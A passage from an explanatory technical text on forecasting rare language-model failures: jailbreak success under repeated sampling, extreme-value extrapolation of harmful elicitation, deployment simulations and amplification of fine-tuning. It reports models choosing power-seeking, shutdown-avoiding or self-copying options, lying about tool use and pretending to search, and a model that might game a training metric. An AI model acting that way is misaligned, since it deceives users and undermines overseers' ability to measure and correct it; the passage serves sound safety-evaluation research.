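The average unsolved share falls gradually while harder items remain, then drops sharply once the model has solved the hardest. If many items have success probabilities near zero, a harder one nearly always remains, so the sharp drop is delayed to a larger number of attempts, *k*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average can then follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in *k* cuts the unsolved share by the same factor.

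The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, makes the calculation explicit. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*α* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*β* − 1). Averaging (1 − *p*)^*k* over it gives an unsolved share of

Γ(*α* + *β*) Γ(*β* + *k*) / [Γ(*β*) Γ(*α* + *β* + *k*)] ≈ [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × *k*^(−*α*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent is *α* alone, because *α* sets the shape of the distribution's lower tail. The share of items with a success probability below some small *x* is proportional to *x*^*α*. After *k* attempts, the unsolved items are mostly those with probabilities below about 1/*k*, and their share is proportional to (1/*k*)^*α*. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the link runs both ways. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears only if the density near zero behaves like *p*^(*b*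 − 1).

They checked this against earlier data on 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests. They fitted the negative logarithm of pass@k, which nearly equals the unsolved share when that share is small. For harmful requests, the exponent was 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Once the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer is small, halving it would take about 15 times as many attempts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four times as many for GPT-4o mini. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law because every request produced a harmful answer within the 10,000 attempts allowed, leaving no tail of very hard items to slow the curve.

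### One hundred items, forty never solved

An item with a success probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt has a 99% chance of going unsolved in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 10,000 attempts. Any item likely to remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts will almost certainly be unsolved after the first 100. A forecast for 10,000 attempts therefore depends almost entirely on the items that were unsolved after 100, which are the ones testers know least about.

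Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 100 items, with these results:

| Successes in 100 attempts | Items | Expected from a Beta curve with *α* = 0.18, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.3 |
| 1 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 2–10 | 19 | 19.2 |
| 11–50 | 22 | 21.7 |
| 51–100 | 12 | 11.6 |

The estimated share of items the model would solve in 10,000 attempts depends on how evaluators treat the 40 items it never solved.

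| Treatment of the 40 never-solved items | Forecast for *k* = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 100% of the remaining 60 |
| Treated as impossible | 60% |
| Treated as censored, with the Beta curve | 82% |

For the first two forecasts, the testers take each item's observed success rate as its true rate. The lowest rate among the 60 solved items is 1%, and an item with that rate would almost certainly be solved within 10,000 attempts. Dropping the other 40 items therefore gives a forecast of nearly 100%, but this selects on the outcome, as in the plot of damaged Challenger flights. Treating the 40 as impossible gives 60%, the share the model had already solved after 100 attempts, and assumes that another 9,900 attempts at each item would solve none of them.

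An observation is *censored* when analysts know only that it lies beyond some limit. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, an item's success probability is probably below 3%, but analysts can't tell how far below. The beta-binomial model, with items in place of drug trials, needs no special rule for this because it assigns a probability to a count of zero, as it does to any other count. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the unsolved share by 100^(−0.18), or 0.44, so the number of unsolved items falls from 40 to about 17.6.

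That figure relies on the shape of the curve in a region where the testers saw no successes. The fitted curve implies that 20 of the items have success probabilities below about 1 in 7,600, but nothing in the data confirms this. An alternative model treats 20 items as impossible and assumes that the success probabilities of the other 80 follow a Beta distribution with *α* = 0.28 and *β* = 1. The counts in the table are only about 1.6 times as probable under the fitted curve as under the alternative. But the alternative lowers the forecast for 10,000 attempts from 82% to 75%, and for a million attempts from 92% to 78%.

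### Better fits from the same attempts

Early forecasts fitted a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and *k*. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several faults in this method. All the points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. The power law also holds only at large *k*, so a line fitted at small *k* can have the wrong slope. Some lines predicted pass rates above 100%.

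Schaeffer and colleagues sorted items into bins by observed success rate, with never-solved items in the lowest bin, and fitted a beta distribution to the bins. Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, later found that this method gives too much weight to success probabilities near zero and so underestimates pass@k at large *k*. They instead fitted a beta-binomial model directly to the number of successes on each item.

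They also changed how testers spend their attempts. Each new attempt goes to the item with the fewest successes, and ties go to the item with the fewest attempts. In the invented set, 34 items had more than ten successes each and took 3,400 attempts in total. Stopping at ten attempts for each of these items would have freed 3,060 attempts, enough to raise the 40 never-solved items from 100 attempts each to 176.

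In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues forecast pass@k at 1,000 attempts for 64 items, using only 256 attempts in total. The square roots of their mean squared errors, in percentage points, are:

| Method | Equal attempts per item | More attempts for hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Beta curve fitted to bins | 17 | 5 |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This test favours the beta-binomial model because the simulated success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution, exactly as the model assumes. Real data from programming, maths and harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts per item as the reference, are a better test. The new method's forecasts were still the closest on these data, and for some models its squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate how much of this gain came from redirecting attempts.

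### Forecasting attack success from 100 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied the beta-binomial model to 159 harmful requests. They tested all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges that decided whether an answer was harmful. They took the true success rates from 10,000 attempts per request. To forecast the share of requests still unsolved after *N* attempts, their preferred method multiplies the share unsolved after *n* attempts by (*n*/*N*)^*α*, as in the worked example.

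The new method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simple baseline, which assumed that observed success rates were the true rates and so treated never-solved requests as impossible, had an average error of 12.04 points. In the hardest case for the new method, the true rate was 88.6%, and the new method predicted 82.5% while the baseline predicted 67.0%.

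The method also did well with less data. Its average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200. Reducing the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

Testing only the first attempt can give the wrong ranking of attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. Forecasting such a reversal requires the whole distribution of successes across requests.

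Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, and two were too high. In half the cases the true rate was above 97%, which left little room to overestimate, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge a tendency to underestimate. A developer relying on such a forecast would tend to think the model safer than it is. The Beta curve also fitted less well than the small average error suggests, since only nine of the 12 cases passed a test of its shape. These forecasts extrapolated tenfold, whereas the invented example extrapolates a hundredfold.

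### What more items cannot settle

Testing more items reduces the noise in a forecast but may not show which curve to extend. Suppose testers make one attempt at each of a million items and half succeed. If every item has a 50% success probability, pass@k at two attempts is 75%, but if half the items are certain successes and the rest are impossible, it is 50%. Testers could distinguish these cases by making a second attempt at each item, but not by making one attempt at each of another million items.

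Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Let *p* be an item's chance of being solved on a single attempt. With *n* attempts per item, even an unlimited number of items is only enough to determine the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*n*. The share of items still unsolved after more than *n* attempts also depends on the averages of higher powers, so except in special cases the counts are compatible with a range of forecasts.

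The width of the range depends on the data. Singh and Singh took four public sets of results with 10,000 attempts per item and asked what 16 attempts per item would have revealed without sampling noise. The highest possible unsolved share at 1,000 attempts was 1.5 times the lowest in the narrowest case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the widest. With 64 attempts per item, the range shrank to about 3% for two of the sets, both of competition maths problems. Modest extrapolation can therefore be well supported even without a Beta curve, if testers make enough attempts at each item.

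They also give a simple bound that needs only the number of never-solved items. For the invented set, this bound puts the true pass rate at 10,000 attempts between 50% and 100%, at 95% confidence. The much narrower answer of 82% comes from the Beta assumption.

The assumption also affects how testers should divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. Feng and colleagues calculate that, for one typical Beta curve and 10,000 attempts in total, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests give the most precise estimate of *α*. That is good advice if the curve is right, but testers who doubt it need more attempts per request, because the results of ten attempts each may be consistent with very different forecasts.

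### Impossible items

A Beta curve puts no probability on a success rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that a model will eventually solve every item. Feng and colleagues note that a hard refusal or a safety filter might make some requests impossible. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that if a share *π*₀ of items is impossible, pass@k can never exceed 1 − *π*₀. Kazdan and colleagues tested a variant of their model that allows a share of items to have a success rate of exactly zero, but testers cannot tell from a run of failures whether an item's rate is zero or just above it.

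Even after thousands of failed attempts, it can be unclear whether a problem is impossible or just very rarely solved. In one data set that Singh and Singh analysed, Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts at each of 87 programming problems, out of 140. If those 87 are impossible, 71% of the 140 problems remain unsolved at 1,000 attempts. If each has a success probability of about 1 in 20,000, as a standard correction assigns, the share is 68%. This difference is small, but at 100,000 attempts the first assumption leaves 62% of the problems unsolved and the second less than 1%.

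When the items are harmful requests, judging errors can hide the ones that are impossible to elicit. Even if the judge only rarely marks a harmless response as harmful, the measured success rate for an impossible request will climb towards 100% as attempts accumulate. The choice of judge already made a difference at 1,000 attempts in tests by Feng and colleagues, where one attack on Llama 3.1 8B had a measured success rate of 98% with one judge and 88% with the other.

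### Correlated attempts

All these calculations treat attempts at the same item as independent. This seems a good approximation for plain repeated sampling. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which a small model made 256 attempts at each of 500 maths problems. After accounting for differences in difficulty between problems, they found a correlation of only 0.0007 between attempts in the same session.

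That result does not cover cases where an attacker learns from each refusal or a company blocks an account after repeated attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which one attempt depends on the last.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the attempts in their harmful-request data were not fully independent, because they came in batches of 60 and stopped after a success. They think this has little effect on their main argument, but suspect it explains why their two estimates of the exponent agreed less closely for harmful requests than for maths problems.

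### The hardest items in a small set

In a finite set of items, the curve at high attempt counts may depend on one or two of them. Llama 3 70B solved one of 127 school maths problems only 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and every other problem more than 20% of the time. That one problem accounts for nearly all of the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts. A Beta curve cannot represent a single very hard item set apart from the rest, and Singh and Singh found that its forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. On the other three data sets, it overstated them by much smaller amounts.

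*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect with 400 harmful requests. The attack success rate did not follow a fixed power law, and the exponential shape that earlier work had reported at the end of the curve is consistent with the test set running out of hard requests. Some requests still had not produced a harmful answer after roughly 10,000 attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general model, in which the far end of the curve depends on how many requests are nearly as resistant as the most resistant one. If even that request has a fixed, nonzero chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, the share of requests that have not yet produced one must eventually fall at least exponentially.

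A benchmark's curve may therefore steepen only because its few hardest requests have succeeded. The far larger set of requests that people could make may include many harder ones, so its curve could keep falling slowly long after the benchmark's reaches zero.

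## Forecasting rare behaviour in deployment from a small evaluation

A developer who repeats the same benchmark requests learns little about the riskiest of the millions of new requests that users will send after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, tried to forecast that risk from 100 to 1,000 test queries. They extrapolated deliberately, then checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 queries not used in the forecasting.

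### Elicitation probabilities

A model may refuse two queries in a test and still be a thousand times as likely to answer one harmfully as the other. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that a single sampled response to it shows the behaviour being tested. The rule of three implies that measuring small probabilities by sampling takes many samples.

Developers can often calculate the probability of a rare response directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability that the model will answer with that sentence, and this takes only one pass through the model. A developer can learn that a harmful sentence has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in response to one query and a one-in-a-thousand chance in response to another, without seeing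 the model produce it.

The calculation covers only one wording, though the same instructions could be phrased in many ways. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one exact sentence, or of its key word given the start of the sentence. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers and counted how many contained the key word anywhere. This allows for other wordings but again requires many samples.

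They made forecasts of three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the queries in deployment. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one event if the model answers each of *n* queries once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to cause trouble.

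### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*, from −2.44 at 0.001% to −1.93 at 0.1% and 0.37 at 50%. They take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and pair each with the share of queries that score at least as high. The top score among 1,000 queries gets a share of about 1 in 1,000, and the tenth about 1 in 100. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share, *S*:

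log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the highest score in a deployment of *n* queries, they find the score *Q* that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−*Q*)). The paper prints log *n* − *b* in the last formula for *Q*, which must be a slip, because its own previous line leads to the plus sign. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a later test of the method, use the plus sign.

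The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the limiting behaviour of maxima as the central limit theorem does for averages. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One describes heavy tails, where very extreme values remain fairly common, and another describes tails with a hard upper limit. Between them is the Gumbel family, in which each fixed increase in score cuts the share of queries that score higher by the same factor, giving a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For a Gumbel distribution with location *μ* and scale *β*, *a* is −1/*β* and *b* is *μ*/*β*, so *Q* = *μ* + *β* log *n*, and every tenfold increase in queries raises the top score by the same amount.

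Elicitation scores are not guaranteed to belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training, where the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct text falls as a power law as compute increases. Searching through more queries is also a kind of optimization, so they expected −log *p* for the best query to fall in the same way, but this has to be tested empirically.

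Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.1%, the tenth highest is 0.001%, and the scores between them lie on a line. Had the developer sampled one answer per query, there would have been a 99.8% chance of a zero-event run. The line has *a* = −4.51 and *b* = −15.62. For 100,000 queries, log *n* is 11.51, so

*Q* = −(11.51 − 15.62)/(−4.51) = −0.91

which corresponds to a probability of 8.3%.

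| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

The printed formula would give 99% for the first row, where the measured value is 0.1%.

The same line predicts that one in 32 million queries has an elicitation probability above 50%. It also predicts about 0.9 events if the model answers 100,000 queries once each, which gives an aggregate risk of 58%. Under the rule of three, a zero-event run of 1,000 single answers gives an upper bound of 300 events in 100,000. The forecast is far more informative, but about 87% of its expected events come from queries so rare that a set of 1,000 probably contains none, so the developer has only the line as evidence for them.

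### How the forecasts performed

Jones and colleagues tested ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit a harmful answer. They divided these into evaluation sets and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. The largest deployment sets used nearly all the queries, so there was only one test per topic and model at that size.

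The comparison model is log-normal, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
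| Aggregate risk, harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

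The log-normal model forecasts behaviour frequency especially badly because the share of queries falls steeply as the score rises. In the worked example, scores that are 0.5 too low make the forecast share almost ten times too small.

The experiment with sampled answers used Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 queries per topic, with 100 answers to each query, or 500 if fewer than ten queries had produced the key word. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47, a factor of three, for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst query in the evaluation. When the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four. But this version needs about ten queries that have already produced the behaviour, so it is little help with a behaviour that never appears in the samples.

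To test for misaligned choices, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. They used 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option. On questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed this probability above 50%, their method's error in worst-query risk was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal model. When they averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

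### Why the line can miss

The line is fitted to only ten points, and the highest has a lot of influence. If the top query in the worked example had an elicitation probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, with the other 999 unchanged, refitting the line would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 8.3% to 43%. Even if the original line were exactly right, the top query in a set of 1,000 would reach 1% about 15% of the time. Larger evaluations help because their ten highest scores lie further into the tail. In the tests on harmful instructions, the average error in worst-query risk fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

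Schwarzer and Niekum show that this noise also biases the forecast. The method assigns the top query of 1,000 a rarity of about 1 in 1,000, but its true rarity varies between evaluations, and on a logarithmic scale the query is rarer than that on average. The forecast therefore tends to be too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in only 34% of cases.

The tail may also curve. The forecast is too high if high scores thin out faster than the line implies, and too low if they thin out more slowly. Ten points are too few to show much about curvature, and even 100 can mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of a model's answers with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts per condition, which put 100 answers in the top 5%, the noise appeared to make the tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts,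 the difference was 30 times smaller. The small samples had all passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference about a third as large as the one in the small samples takes at least 1,570 answers in the tail of each condition.

Zhou's larger samples offer some support for the Gumbel assumption. After a transformation similar to that of Jones and colleagues, the tails of two of the four models were statistically indistinguishable from the Gumbel shape. The other two models had somewhat lighter tails, so a straight-line extrapolation would overestimate their risk.

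A more dangerous problem arises when the worst kind of query is too rare to appear in the evaluation. Even a line that fits the data well then describes only the other queries.

Something similar seems to happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

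Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords outside the training set. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, so developers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

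Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when attackers change their approach or users find new uses for a model. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a mild version of such a change in the password game by fitting the line only to the gentlest type of attack, and the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk on unseen queries directly from the distribution of elicitation probabilities. If a share *F* of queries has an elicitation probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is 1 − *F*^*n*. They tested this on 7,725 queries, using 30% as the evaluation set and the other 70% to stand in for deployment. Using the observed share for *F* avoids any assumption about the tail, but if no evaluation query exceeds *τ*, *F* is 1 and the forecast risk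 is zero for any number of new queries. A developer who needs a forecast for a *τ* above the highest observed probability still has to assume a curve for the tail.

### Estimating and scoring tiny probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already studied the related problem of estimating how often a random input makes a model pick a particular token. Their model always picks its most likely next token, so all the randomness is in the input. The frequency they estimate is close to a behaviour frequency in Jones and colleagues, because on a two-option question, a model that always picks its most likely answer will choose the misaligned one whenever the elicitation probability is above 50%.

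Wu and Hilton used very small models, with one to four layers, and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under random sampling.

One family of methods searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Its main method splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every pairing, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The search methods were more accurate overall. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the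 behaviour.

To compare the methods, they needed a way to score estimates of very small probabilities. Ordinary squared error hardly distinguishes an estimate of one in a million from one in a billion. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *e*:

*p*/*e* − ln(*p*/*e*) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test, but an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

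Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is. Leaving out an optional extra weight for the rarest events, it is

*p*^(*α* − 2) × ∫ (*t* − *p*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *e*

The small constant *ε* keeps the result finite, and *α* sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With *ε* close to zero, the penalties for a tenfold error are:

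| *α* | Underestimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The choice of *α* changed which method looked best on Wu and Hilton's test. With *α* at 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's new method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. With *α* at 2, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. Both results come from the same tiny models. The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a probability of one in a billion produces only about four events in 4.3 billion runs.

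Jones and colleagues measured error in orders of magnitude, so a tenfold underestimate counts the same as a tenfold overestimate. Weighting underestimates more heavily would probably widen the line's advantage over the log-normal model, which underestimated more often and by larger amounts.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and later in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

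| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The forecast for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low and wrong about the direction of change. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how web tools behave. They estimate that with a perfect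 simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and filed the revised forecasts in the table on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Neither set was significantly better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, an assumption that is hard to beat when many rates barely change. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption for eight.

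The simulation did better than OpenAI's existing test, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing test predicted only seven. For extremism, the existing test gave a failure rate of 0.0% for all four models, while the rate in deployment varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000.

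The same grader scored both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any kind of misbehaviour it overlooks would be missing from both. Close agreement between them shows that the simulation resembles real use, but it does not show that the counts are right.

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the rate in deployment. WildChat contains few examples of tool use or long tasks, and errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with them.

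OpenAI counted events directly and didn't extrapolate to rarer ones, so these comparisons don't test the line that Jones and colleagues use for extrapolation. OpenAI says its method works only for events that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages.

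## Estimating a rare failure by making it more common

When failures are rare enough, counting them takes too many samples, even in a realistic simulation. A developer can sometimes make a failure more common, measure it there, and calculate its rate in the real model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make the failure more common by reversing the training that made it rare.

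The running example is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, fine-tuned to write safer code. The model has to complete a function that compares a secret token supplied by a user with the expected one. Python's ordinary `==` comparison can take slightly longer when more of the token is correct, which helps an attacker guess it piece by piece. The library function `compare_digest` avoids this, so an answer that uses `==` counts as a failure. The fine-tuned model typically produces no failures in 2,000 samples. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 0.15%. But the original model's rate may already have been that low, so we can't tell from this count whether the fine-tuning helped.

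### Reversing the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the probability that a model gives to each possible next token. Call the model before fine-tuning *M* and the model after it *N*. For a possible next token *u* after the text *h*, the amplified model has the probability

*p*_α(*u* | *h*) = *p*_M(*u* | *h*) × [*p*_M(*u* | *h*) / *p*_N(*u* | *h*)]^α / *Z*_α(*h*)

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives *M*, and setting it to −1 gives *N*. A positive α goes past *M* in the opposite direction from *N*, so tokens that the fine-tuning suppressed become more likely than they were before it.

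In 2025, the AI research company Goodfire used this kind of amplification to find rare behaviours, but did not estimate their rates. It fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, some of which was bad. The model then gave harmful answers to an unrelated prompt, but too rarely for a tester to notice easily. Amplification made these answers common.

Suppose, as an invented single-token example, that fine-tuning cut the probability of an unsafe token from 1% to 0.1%. At α = 1, the formula multiplies the original 1% by ten, and normalizing by *Z* reduces the result to 9.3%. The last column shows the failure rate a developer would estimate for the fine-tuned model by extending a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, from each measuring point.

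| α | Failure rate | Estimate for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (fine-tuned model) | 0.1% | |
| 0 (original model) | 1% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 0.14% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 91% | 40% |

The rate rises about tenfold with each step at first, then flattens because it can't exceed 100%. A line drawn at α = 1 gives an estimate close to the true 0.1%, while a line drawn at α = 3 gives one that is 400 times too high. The developer therefore needs a point where failures are common enough to count but the curve hasn't started to bend.

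### Choosing where to measure

A developer could find that point by measuring the failure rate at many values of α, but a judge or a security test would have to check every answer. Reichherzer and colleagues avoid most of this work with a scan that needs no labels. They generate 128 answers at each of 13 to 23 values of α and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. This calculation requires only the token probabilities.

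If amplification only made failures more common, the divergence would level off at −ln *q* once every answer was a failure, where *q* is the original model's failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues use this plateau to convert each divergence into a rough failure rate. Amplification also changes the answers in other ways, which distorts these rates, so they use them only to choose where to measure. The preferred rule is to find the highest stretch of three neighbouring intervals over which the logarithm of the rough rate rises at a nearly constant slope, and to measure at the upper end of that stretch.

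The choice of measuring point strongly affects the accuracy of the estimates. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved it one unit of α higher, only six of 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts. With the point two units lower, 29 were within that range, and four cases had no estimate.

### A slope from one batch

In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed at the measuring point, α = 4.5. To estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate from there, the developer needs the slope of the line. An earlier method, logit-path extrapolation, measures the failure rate at several values of α and fits a line through the logarithms of those rates. Reichherzer and colleagues tried this first with four batches, totalling 4,096 labelled answers, and came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts. Their new method gets the slope from one batch.

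The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. If α rises slightly, the probability of each failing answer grows by its own percentage. The failure rate grows by the average of these percentages, weighted by how common each answer is among the failures. A batch of random failures contains the answers in those proportions, so the developer can take a plain average of the percentages over the batch.

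The growth rate for one answer is its *score*. At each token, the developer takes the logarithm of the ratio *p*_M/*p*_N for the token that the amplified model chose, and subtracts the average of that logarithm over all the tokens it might have chosen. Adding these differences along the answer gives the score. If *P*\* is the failure rate at the measuring point α\*, and *s* is the average score of the failures there, the estimated rate at another setting β is

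*P*(β) = *P*\* × exp[(β − α\*)*s*]

For the secret-token model, β is −1 and the distance is 5.5, so an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7. The error from a bend in the curve grows faster, with the square of the distance. The batch gives some information about the bend at the measuring point but none about bends further along.

Published counts for a different coding task allow a full check. The model must write a function that reads a file in YAML, a text format often used for settings, and converts it to another format. One way of reading YAML can let a malicious file run code. A failure is a function that handles ordinary test files correctly but fails a test with a malicious one. Here *M* and *N* are versions of the model saved after six and eight steps of the same fine-tuning run.

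At α\* = 0.61, 90 of 1,024 answers failed, or 8.8%. The published estimates imply a slope of about 4.3, so the estimate for the later version is

0.088 × exp(−1.61 × 4.3) ≈ 0.0087%

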